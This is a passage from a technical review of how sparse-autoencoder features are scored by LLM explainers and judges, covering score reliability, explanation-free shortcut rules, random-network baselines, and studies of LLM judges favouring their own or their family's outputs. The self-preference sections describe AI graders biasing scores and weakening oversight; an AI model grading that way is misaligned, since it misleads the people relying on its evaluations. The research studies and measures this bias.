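The shared shift is also suspicious. On Apertus, the averages for the five samples were 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128, nearly the same pattern as on Pythia, although the two models have no features in common. The purity averages also rose and fell together. Random sampling should not produce this pattern, because chance differences mostly cancel in an average over more than 150 features.

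One possible cause is the random seed. If each draw used a single seed for all features, it would have picked the same ranks out of the 100 snippets, in the same order, for every feature. If Gemini Flash tends to give higher numbers to earlier snippets, all the scores would then move together. This is speculative, but if it is right, part of what the study counts as sampling variation is judge bias.

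The shift also weakens the study's main example. One Pythia feature received almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations, in all five samples, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the snippets used for scoring caused the difference, and they are right that the explanation can't have caused it. But after subtracting each sample's average score, four of the five scores lie within 0.14 of one another, so most of the variation was common to all features.

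Simulation may also have been noisier here than in other studies. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but in the printed prompt the simulator is told to give one number per snippet. If that prompt was used, each score is a correlation over a handful of numbers. With 20 snippets and no real relationship, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 0.23. The standard deviations within the Pythia samples were 0.21 to 0.35. The near-zero reliability may therefore not apply to simulation with token-level predictions.

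### Real differences between corpora

The ICC across corpora can be low even when the scores are accurate. On the Pile, one Pythia feature's explanation was about products and services and scored 0.813 in simulation. On Wikipedia, its explanation was about disclosures and directives and scored 0.444. If the feature responds to something clear in commercial text but to a jumble of things in encyclopedia articles, both scores are correct. Another feature's explanation changed from bacteria on the Pile to computer viruses on GitHub, but its simulation score fell only from 0.874 to 0.793.

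van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They reply that the scores are unstable even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. As evidence they cite a lift of 0.68 for the top ten features by simulation. That figure is identical to the average over all the pairs of corpora on Pythia, so it may not describe this pair. The Pile is also a mixture of many kinds of text, which leaves room for real differences from C4.

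A new corpus or sample also changes both the explanation and the snippets used to score it. The algebra feature shows that the score can change when the explanation stays the same, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens. Scoring each explanation on the snippets from every sample would have separated the two causes.

### The comparison with SAE architecture

The study's main claim is that choices in the pipeline account for more variance than the architecture of the SAE. These are the published shares in percent, again with Pythia first:

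| Metric | Corpus | Sample | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The main text puts the architecture share at 11% or less, while this table, from the appendix, has 15% for detection on Apertus. Either way it is small. It is less clear what the shares measure. The paper's model for a score is

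score = mean + feature + corpus + sample + explainer + architecture

Every term after the mean is a main effect, which raises or lowers all the scores in a condition by the same amount. The model has no interaction terms, which would capture cases such as a feature scoring well on one corpus and badly on another. Main effects of the pipeline do not change the ranking of features, so a large one would not matter to anyone who only wants the best features.

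However, the published shares can't be main effects alone. In fuzzing on Pythia, the four wordings had averages between 0.563 and 0.567, and the four corpora had averages between 0.533 and 0.572. By these figures, the main effect of paraphrase has about a hundredth of the variance of the main effect of corpus, yet the published shares are 29% for paraphrase and 48% for corpus. Most of the paraphrase share must therefore come from changes in individual features' scores, which do disturb rankings. The table also gives no share for features, although the model includes them, so readers can't compare the noise with the signal.

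This comparison puts architecture at a disadvantage. The three SAEs have different features, so the study cannot compare the same feature across SAEs, and the architecture share can reflect only differences between averages. The four other shares, which the study adds together for the comparison, include feature-level noise.

That noise matters much less when comparing whole SAEs. With 250 features and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of an average is about 0.02. On Pythia, the standard SAE averaged 0.756 in simulation and the Matryoshka SAE 0.602, a gap too large for feature-level noise to explain. Testing both SAEs on the same corpus and samples also cancels most of any shared shift. The shift doesn't cancel when two papers use different corpora or samples, so the warning against comparing scores across papers is well founded.

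These results don't show that one architecture is better. On Apertus the Matryoshka SAE had the highest simulation average of the three, and on Pythia the gap between it and the standard SAE disappeared in fuzzing.

The 15% share for detection on Apertus may not be an effect of architecture. The BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 there, compared with 0.619 and 0.618 for the other two. But what appears to be the same BatchTopK set-up averaged 0.617 in the explainer experiment. Some unreported difference between the runs changed the score as much as switching architectures did.

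### Few conditions, and one scorer

Each experiment changed one part of the pipeline and kept the rest fixed, so the design is only partly crossed. It can't show, for example, whether GPT-4o-mini is better than Gemini Flash at explaining code features but worse at explaining prose features. For this reason, van der Ben and colleagues describe their variance estimates as approximate.

There are also few conditions. A variance estimated from two explainers is based on a single difference, and its 95% interval would run from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. The published interval for the explainer's share of simulation variance on Pythia is 4% to 7%. An interval this narrow can only reflect the choice of features, so it is almost no help in predicting what a third explainer would do.

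The study used the same scorer throughout, so the scorer is a hidden facet, and the study does not estimate how severely it grades. Chen makes the same objection about cues that are present in every setting and so add no variance.

The study also does not measure a same-family effect. In simulation on Pythia, Gemini Flash gave its own explanations an average score of 0.740 and GPT-4o-mini's 0.753. These scores don't rule out favouritism, because GPT-4o-mini's explanations may have been better by more than the 0.013 gap, and only a second scorer could show whether they were.

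Kim and colleagues also used a single scorer, and their data have a similar gap. They nevertheless describe agreement among their fuzzing, detection and embedding scores as a consensus among scorers.

### The stability check and the reporting checklist

van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their own pipeline before they interpret a difference in scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times while changing one factor, by default the sample, because it is cheap to repeat and often the least stable. On Pythia, this experiment took 5,970 model calls. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-k lift is at least 2. Comparing the explanations is not a substitute, since explanations from different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.892 on Pythia while simulation scores had no measurable reliability.

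In this study, all four metrics fail the ICC part of the default check on both models. The lift part is too easy to pass, because with 195 or more features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature already have a lift of 2. Researchers should also calculate all three versions of the ICC, as Liljequist and colleagues advise. If consistency is high but absolute agreement is low, the conditions shift every score but keep the ranking, so the scores can still be used to pick out features.

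The accompanying reporting checklist covers the corpus, the method of selecting examples, the number of samples, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability, but not the scorer. Two papers could satisfy every item and still have used judges that differ in severity as much as Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on the Brazilian essays.

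## Scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

When van der Ben and colleagues varied the pipeline, they could detect only the errors that changed along with it. To see what this misses, suppose a feature's score is

score = q + s + e

where q is the quality of the explanation, s is credit that the test gives away whatever the explanation is, and e is noise that differs between repetitions. The reliability of the scores is then

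σ²(q + s) / [σ²(q + s) + σ²(e)]

If every explanation were equally worthless, q would not vary, but the reliability could still be close to 1 because s varies between features. If s were the same for every feature, it would raise every score without affecting the variance.

Chen looked for this kind of credit in the test items by working out how well simple rules can score without the explanation or the text.

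### Why the marks give away the answer

For fuzzing, a program has to mark some tokens in every snippet. In activating snippets, Neuronpedia's program marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's maximum. Non-activating snippets have no activations to go by, so the program marks tokens at random. In each one, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in the activating snippets, rounded up.

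These counts don't match, because n includes weakly active tokens that the program leaves unmarked. Suppose an activating snippet has activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1 on four tokens and zero elsewhere. The program marks only the first two but counts all four as active. If the other activating snippets are similar, every non-activating snippet gets four marks. On the stored GPT-2 runs, non-activating snippets have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9. On the Gemma-2-2B runs, the averages are 19.9 and 9.2.

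A rule can therefore answer yes unless a snippet has exactly n marks. Chen tested this rule and several others on 1,001 stored runs for 500 random GPT-2 features and on 27 runs for 12 Gemma features:

| Rule for answering yes | GPT-2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The number of marks is not n | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the run's largest number | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| The marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.730 |
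| The middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.552 |
| Stored model scorers | 0.838 | 0.794 |

All the figures are balanced accuracies. Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code. The same code reproduced the stored order of the snippets in every run, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

The first rule has an unfair advantage because it uses n, which the program calculates from the activations that the scorer is supposed to predict. The next two rules need only the marks. Chen devised them after seeing the first results, then tested them unchanged on 500 new GPT-2 features. The rule based on the run's largest number of marks scored 0.902 and the span rule scored 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the model scorers. On Gemma, neither rule clearly beat the scorers. The middle-token rule works on GPT-2 because Neuronpedia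 cuts the snippets so that the strongest activation is usually in the middle, whereas in the longer Gemma snippets it can be anywhere.

No rule that uses only the marks can exceed a limit set by how differently the program marks the two kinds of snippet:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ · (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between activating and non-activating snippets in how often their marks have any given property. Every non-activating snippet has n marks, so for the first rule TV is the share of activating snippets with a different number. On GPT-2 that share is about 94%, so the limit is 0.97, which the rule reaches. If both kinds of snippet had the same distribution of marks, TV would be zero and no such rule could do better than 0.5.

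Other pipelines have similar faults. The current version of Delphi marks the same position in every non-activating snippet but in only 4.3% of activating ones, so a rule based on that position scores 0.978. In simulation scoring on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 snippets, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. OpenAI's tests of single neurons mix strongly activating passages with random ones. On 400 of those neurons, a predictor given each passage's average activation but not its tokens scores 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

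### Whether the model scorers used the marks

These results show that a scorer could do well by counting marks, but Chen found no sign that the stored scorers did so. In the GPT-2 runs, 613 activating snippets had n marks. A scorer that relied on the count would reject these more often than other activating snippets. Llama 3.1 70B accepted them about as often as the others, and Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly more often. But Gemini may have used the middle token. It accepted activating snippets 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, compared with 4 points for Llama. Another possible explanation is that snippets with off-centre activations are harder to judge, but Llama had little trouble with the same ones.

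Chen also removed the mark cues by giving each non-activating snippet the marks of an activating one. The score of the rule that counts marks fell to 0.499. Llama, which Chen ran locally for this test, scored 0.861 with the original marks, and removing the cues changed its score by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003). This is strong evidence that the cues weren't raising Llama's score. Gemma 3 27B, which replaced Gemini because Gemini was no longer available, scored 0.028 higher without the cues, although a quarter of its replies were malformed.

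The evidence on rankings is weaker. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score 0.03 higher for the larger of two SAEs on Gemma-2-9B. Counting marks works slightly worse on the larger SAE, so a scorer that relied on the count would have understated this gap. With Llama as the scorer, removing the cues changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama scored the larger SAE slightly lower even with the cues present, so this experiment did not reproduce the published order.

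Chen tested the ranking of individual features by comparing Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's snippets with its scores on ordinary web text. The rank correlation was 0.732, and a preregistered test found no sign that the position of the activation had distorted the ranking. Chen then planted a position cue to check whether the test could detect one, and it never did in 200 attempts with half the features affected. The cue had raised the scores without changing their order much, so the test had little to detect. The results don't show that published rankings are wrong, but the test might have missed it if they were.

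Jev also scored lower on the web text, at 0.331 compared with 0.478, but losing the position cue did not cause the drop. Chen tested this in a follow-up by varying snippet length and centring separately. Using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring the activation lowered it by 0.006.

### When a score counts as evidence

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions. Let S be the best score that any explanation-free rule, from a set chosen in advance, achieves on the same items. Then

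score with the real explanation > S

score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S

A shuffled explanation belongs to a different feature. The first condition excludes scores that the test's construction could account for. The second excludes scorers that do well from the text alone, which is possible. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's snippets, and it scored 0.526. The same model trained without any explanations scored 0.438.

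The stored GPT-2 fuzzing scores fail the first condition, because 0.838 is below 0.969. With matched marks, the best mark-only rule falls to about 0.5 and Llama easily meets the condition. That experiment suggests that Llama, at least, was not relying on the marks. A score can therefore fail the condition even when the scorer applied the explanation properly, if the items were too easy to answer in another way.

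The web text gave a cleaner test of simulation. Chen cut 64-token windows with the strongest activation at a random position, and used five activating and five random windows for nearly every feature. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models were clearly using the explanations.

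Taken literally, though, Jev would pass the second condition and Llama would fail it. The best rule that always picks the same position scored 0.015 on these windows, between the two shuffled scores. Differences of a few thousandths are surely noise, so the condition needs a margin for sampling error. The result also depends on which explanation-free rules the researcher includes. A predictor given each window's average activation scored 0.166, and Jev's lead over it was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Chen treats this predictor as a ceiling rather than a competing rule because it uses the true activations.

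### Features of random networks

A scorer can read the explanation, apply it correctly and still produce a score that researchers misinterpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks that had learned little or nothing in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The features of these networks scored similarly to those of trained networks, so a high score on its own is not evidence that a model has learned a concept.

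The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with its untrained initial state and two randomised versions. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size, and the other kept only the trained embeddings, the vectors through which tokens enter and leave the network. In a control condition, a token received a new random vector each time it appeared, so even the identity of words was lost. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each sparse autoencoder.

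On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped at every layer tested, while the control was close to chance. Trained networks had a clearer advantage among the smallest models. This partly agrees with a 2023 study by Anthropic, in which scores did separate trained from random one-layer networks.

The random networks' features were mostly simple. One was active on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "small". Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the tokens on which a feature is active:

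H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy H is calculated from pₜ, the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. It is zero when the feature is active on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained networks, entropy increased from layer to layer, and some features had both high entropy and high scores. In the random networks, entropy stayed low, and the features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. The trained networks therefore contained more complex features that the scorer could still recognise, but the average scores didn't show this.

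Participants in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* replied that single-token features are the easiest to explain, and that the results reflect a problem with the evaluation rather than with SAEs. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs find learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. A scorer can correctly mark a feature as active on "trainers" even if the network has learned nothing interesting.

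### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. In the first baseline, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In the second, they started out random and could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder directions were random and fixed.

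GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features from each SAE and predicted which of 100 text sequences would activate them. The headline result is an accuracy of 0.87 for a baseline against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. These are results on other measures for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
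| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept detection measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Fact editing measures whether changing the features alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so the usual measures can't be used to establish that features are meaningful. Their own significance tests are more mixed. The trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on fact editing, across layers, models and designs. The interpretability scores come from a single run, so they have no comparable test.

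The near-match in interpretability is also less surprising because the scorer predicts when a feature is active. That depends on the encoder, which was fully trained in both baselines with a restricted decoder. In the baseline with random encoder directions, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This baseline is the fairest test of whether random features get low scores, and most of them did.

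A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start without being very close to random. For example, 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times a meaningful direction at right angles to it meets the limit, and has a similarity of 0.6 with the meaningful direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given meaningful direction has almost no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with a random start, but a feature could still align substantially with a meaningful direction that is farther from its start.

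The paper describes its findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. The method is still a useful baseline for new SAE designs, since a design that can't beat a partly random SAE has little evidence in its favour.

### Scoring features without explanations

Paulo and Belrose's intruder test uses no explanation. The judge sees five snippets and looks for the one that doesn't activate the feature. They argue that a feature is interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which examples belong to it, even if nobody can describe it in a sentence. They served as the human judges themselves and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the strongest tenth of activations. Human accuracy was below 30% for only about one feature in seven.

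They also tried a method that takes less compute, using a small embedding network to measure how similar activating snippets are to one another. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder test, much lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Fuzzing, which needs an explanation, had a correlation of 0.69.

The highlights in the intruder test could still reveal which snippet is the intruder. The program highlights random tokens in the intruder, using the average number highlighted in the activating snippets, rounded down. This avoids most of the difference in number that Chen found, but random highlights are likely to be more scattered than real activations. Testing a rule that always picks the snippet with the most scattered highlights would show how much this matters. Agreement between people and models can't rule out this cue, since both saw the same highlights.

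Removing the explanation also wouldn't solve the problem that Heap and colleagues found. If four snippets have "trainers" highlighted and one has some other word highlighted, any competent judge would pick the odd one out, whether the network was trained or random.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it measures what researchers use it to measure. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with the quality it is meant to measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.81 therefore allows a correlation of up to 0.90, but the correlation could still be zero.

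Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested both properties for the measures in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. Over five runs with different random seeds on the same SAE, the average explanation score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin calculates that two single runs need to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. These scores average over many features, so they are consistent with the poor reliability that van der Ben and colleagues found for individual features.

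Targeted Probe Perturbation, another of the measures, shows that a repeatable score can mislead. It removes the features most closely linked to one category, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms recognition of that category more than recognition of others. With 500 features removed, its results varied by only 2.8% between runs, but the scores got worse as the SAE was trained for longer. A researcher who trusted these scores would conclude that longer training makes an SAE worse.

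Chanin tested validity more directly with artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to count how many of them an SAE had found. Explanation scores can't be tested this way because the artificial features are random directions with no meaning for an explainer to describe. Random networks and partly random SAEs are a partial substitute. Researchers can use them to check whether low-quality features get low scores, but not whether scores rise as quality improves.

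## Whether judges favour explanations from their own model family

Chen's test with shuffled explanations shows whether a scorer uses an explanation at all, but not whether it makes better use of explanations from its own model family. If it does, a comparison of explainers partly measures which of them belong to the scorer's family. This may have happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 outscored human experts in a comparison it also graded.

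Most of the evidence comes from models that grade ordinary text, such as chat answers, medical advice and computer code. Same-family effects are common there, but their size varies widely and researchers disagree about the cause.

### Four sources of the extra score

At least four things can raise a score when the writer and the judge are related:

- Recognition: the judge detects that it wrote the text and marks it up.
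- Familiar style: the judge prefers the phrasing, layout or tone that its own training produced, whoever wrote the text.
- Shared errors: models with similar training hold some of the same false beliefs, so the judge accepts the writer's mistakes.
- Ease of communication: the judge understands the text better because both models use words in the same way.

All four causes produce the same pattern in the scores, but not all of them are biases. Recognition is a bias for any purpose, because who wrote an explanation has no bearing on whether it is right. Shared errors are a bias for anyone who wants to know what is true. A preference for familiar style is a bias unless the eventual readers share it.

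Models from the same family may find each other's explanations easier to understand. Whether this biases a score depends mostly on what the explanations are for. If one Claude model will use another's explanations to monitor a system, a Claude scorer correctly measures how well that will work. If people or other developers' models will read the explanations, the same score is too high. OpenAI had this second case in mind in 2023 when it checked that people also preferred the high-scoring explanations.

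### Early evidence and a stricter control

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models better at recognising their own news summaries also tended to favour them more when judging. But a model that writes the best summaries should prefer its own, so later studies counted only the cases in which a judge chose its own answer over a better one.

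This still isn't enough, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A judge that got a question wrong may not know enough to grade answers to it, so a vote for its own wrong answer may be a guess. They therefore compared two probabilities on the same question, with the same better answer as the alternative:

excess = P(vote for its own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

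They applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries. GPT-4 had chosen its own worse summaries with average probabilities of 49% and 47% on the two sets of articles, but it chose other models' worse summaries more often, by 18 and 23 percentage points. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so this reversal is only as reliable as GPT-5's judgement.

Across the experiments, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The 89.6% is the mean of relative reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the effect changed sign. The remaining effect was often larger in bigger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was 2.8 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 19.3 points for the one with 72 billion.

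Shared errors probably don't explain this remainder, because the results were similar when the control answers had to contain the same mistake as the judge's own answer. However, the method may miss a preference for the judge's model family. If some control answers came from other models in that family, the subtraction would remove any favour they received.

### The same text before different judges

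Another way to rule out differences in quality is to keep the text fixed and change the judge. In a study of medical advice, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from US doctors. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, two from each. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the measure is

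rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own author

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). General leniency can't add to this figure, because every judge assigns the same eight ranks. The seven other judges include a sibling of the model that wrote the answer, so any favour between siblings makes the measured bias smaller. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

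These figures reflect agreement on substance as well as a judge's preference for its own answers or style. A model that recommends a certain drug as the right treatment will also give high rankings to other answers that recommend it. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether that judge is wrong about the drug or more accurate than the other seven.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked at families instead of single models. They crossed four families of older open-weight models, so that a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts. No model judged its own text. Support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers win, with ties counting as half:

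| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Lift | Naive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

The lift compares different judges' support for the same family's answers, so the quality of those answers cancels out. It is positive for all four families and averages 0.067. The naive measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. This makes Qwen look very biased because Qwen wrote the best answers, and it hides Yi's bias because Yi wrote the worst.

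Awuni and colleagues also controlled for quality in a regression, using human raters' verdicts in one version, and the effect did not shrink. This adds little support, because every answer, whatever its quality, had one judge from its own family and three from others, so controlling for quality could hardly have changed the result. A more serious problem is that 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. The study counts these as ties, which probably makes the lift smaller than it would be with more consistent judges.

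A third study seems to contradict this pattern. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equally good. Eight models favoured their own answer, nine favoured the other answer and three showed almost no preference. Self-preference values ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

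To remove general preferences for length or style, the study subtracts a baseline calculated from pairs of answers by other models. But each answer in those pairs takes a turn as the target, so the baseline is half the rate at which a judge keeps its choice when the order changes. It doesn't measure whether other judges also like LongCat's answers. A model would therefore appear to favour its own answers if its style were popular, and to disfavour them if its style were unpopular. This makes the study's negative values weak evidence that some models dislike their own work.

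### Self-preference as an interaction

Dividing a score into the judge's leniency, the writer's quality and an extra amount for particular pairs makes these comparisons easier to check. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute do this in *Skewed Score*, a statistical framework for automated graders. For ratings from 1 to 10, their regression is

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model) + β₃(grader, model)

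Here φ is a position on a continuous scale, and estimated cut-points divide that scale into the ten ratings. β₀ is the overall level, β₁ is the grader's leniency, and β₂ is the quality of the model that wrote the answer. β₃ is the interaction, the amount by which a grader rates a particular model higher or lower than the other terms predict. It serves the same purpose as the extra term for judge and group in the Rasch model.

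With graders A and B and answers from models A and B, the earlier comparison of model A's lead under two scorers becomes a difference between two differences. The grader comes first in each bracket:

[φ(A, A) − φ(A, B)] − [φ(B, A) − φ(B, B)]

β₀, β₁ and β₂ all cancel, so only interaction terms remain. Dubois and colleagues instead compare individual values of β₃. That is riskier, because they don't require those values to sum to zero, and some of a grader's leniency can end up in them. Even the double difference can't show which grader is partial. A may favour its own answers, or B may favour its own, and a third grader would have to settle it. The data in the paper are simulated, so they demonstrate the method and not the size of the effect in real models.

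An earlier study on real data shows that the β₂ term matters. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts and had three people rate each answer. Their regression predicts a judge's rating from the human rating, the judge's leniency, and separate terms for self-bias and family bias. They found positive self-bias in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and negative self-bias in Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, about 0.02 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but average ratings mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.02 could change a ranking.

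This regression has no term for the model that wrote the answer and relies on the human ratings to capture quality. The raters agreed little on average, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. If GPT-4o's answers were better than the raters noticed, every competent judge would rate them higher, but the regression would count GPT-4o's own higher ratings as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the human ratings could inflate their estimates. This is less of a concern because they got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from a separate model family.

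An interaction term measures the total same-family effect, but not how much of it comes from recognition, style, shared errors or better understanding.

### Style seems to matter more than recognition

If judges favoured their own text because they recognised it, telling them who wrote each answer should strengthen the effect. When Ansari and colleagues did this for 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places. The judges might already have recognised their own answers, so the result isn't conclusive.

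Better evidence comes from *Preference Leakage*, in which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on 30,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the three large models judge the students' answers. GPT-4o and Gemini clearly favoured their own students, with a leakage score of 23.6% for students based on Mistral. If the two students were otherwise evenly matched, each judge would have preferred its own in about 62% of comparisons. The effect isn't universal, since there was almost none between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

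When judges saw one text at a time, they were 41% to 53% accurate at telling whether it came from their own students, about what guessing would give. But a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written a text 82.4% of the time. The students had picked up recognisable habits, and judges apparently favoured those habits without being able to identify their source.

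Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove particular features. Rewriting the style cut the leakage score between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and rewriting the format cut it to 9.8%. Rewriting may also have made the answers more alike in general, which would weaken any preference. Style may therefore account for less than these drops suggest.

Awuni and colleagues measured how familiar an answer was to a judge by the probability the judge assigned to each token. The typical probability was about 0.50 for answers from the judge's own family and 0.25 for answers from other families. Adding this measure to their regression reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116. They point out that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, since shared training could make a text both easier to predict and more convincing.

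Judges may still favour their own outputs partly because they recognise them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found that judges that were better at identifying their own outputs preferred them more. A distinctive style could produce this correlation too, by making a text both easier to identify and easier to like.

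The leakage experiments also make it harder to choose an independent judge. The score was 8.9% when the judge was a sibling from the same series as the model that supplied the training data, and 2.8% when it came from a different series. When the judge's influence passed through two rounds of training on generated text, the score was still about 20%. A model from another developer that trained on the explainer's output could therefore be more closely related to the explainer than a model from the explainer's own series. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for anyone to check whether this is the case.

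### Shared errors

Two accurate models will agree on most questions by chance, so a measure of shared errors has to allow for accuracy. A standard one is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, k is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure by using the models' probabilities and by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement.

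In one study, nine AI judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges passed more answers from models whose errors resembled their own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

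A judge can score models similar to itself more highly without favouring them. Without an answer key, it relies on its own beliefs, so it accepts any wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, even across developers. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less with stronger models.

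An answer key can expose a judge's bias towards its own outputs but doesn't prevent it. Pombal and colleagues used tasks for which a program can check each requirement, such as whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge marked a failed requirement as met, then divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. On instructions such as "no commas", the ratios were mostly close to 1, and only two of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. On code, GPT-5 made this error at 20.15 times the rate for its own outputs as for unrelated models' outputs.

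GPT-5 judged 97% of all the code tests correctly, so its error rate on other models' code, the denominator of the ratio, was very low. The ratio can therefore be large without extreme favouritism. GPT-5 would also probably have fixed any fault it could see while writing its own code, so the faults that remain are the ones it tends to miss. Roytburg and colleagues' control, which uses other models' failures on the same problems, would help to separate this blind spot from favouritism.

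Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference without removing it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far the votes in such juries depend on one another. If ρ is the correlation between errors, n votes are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

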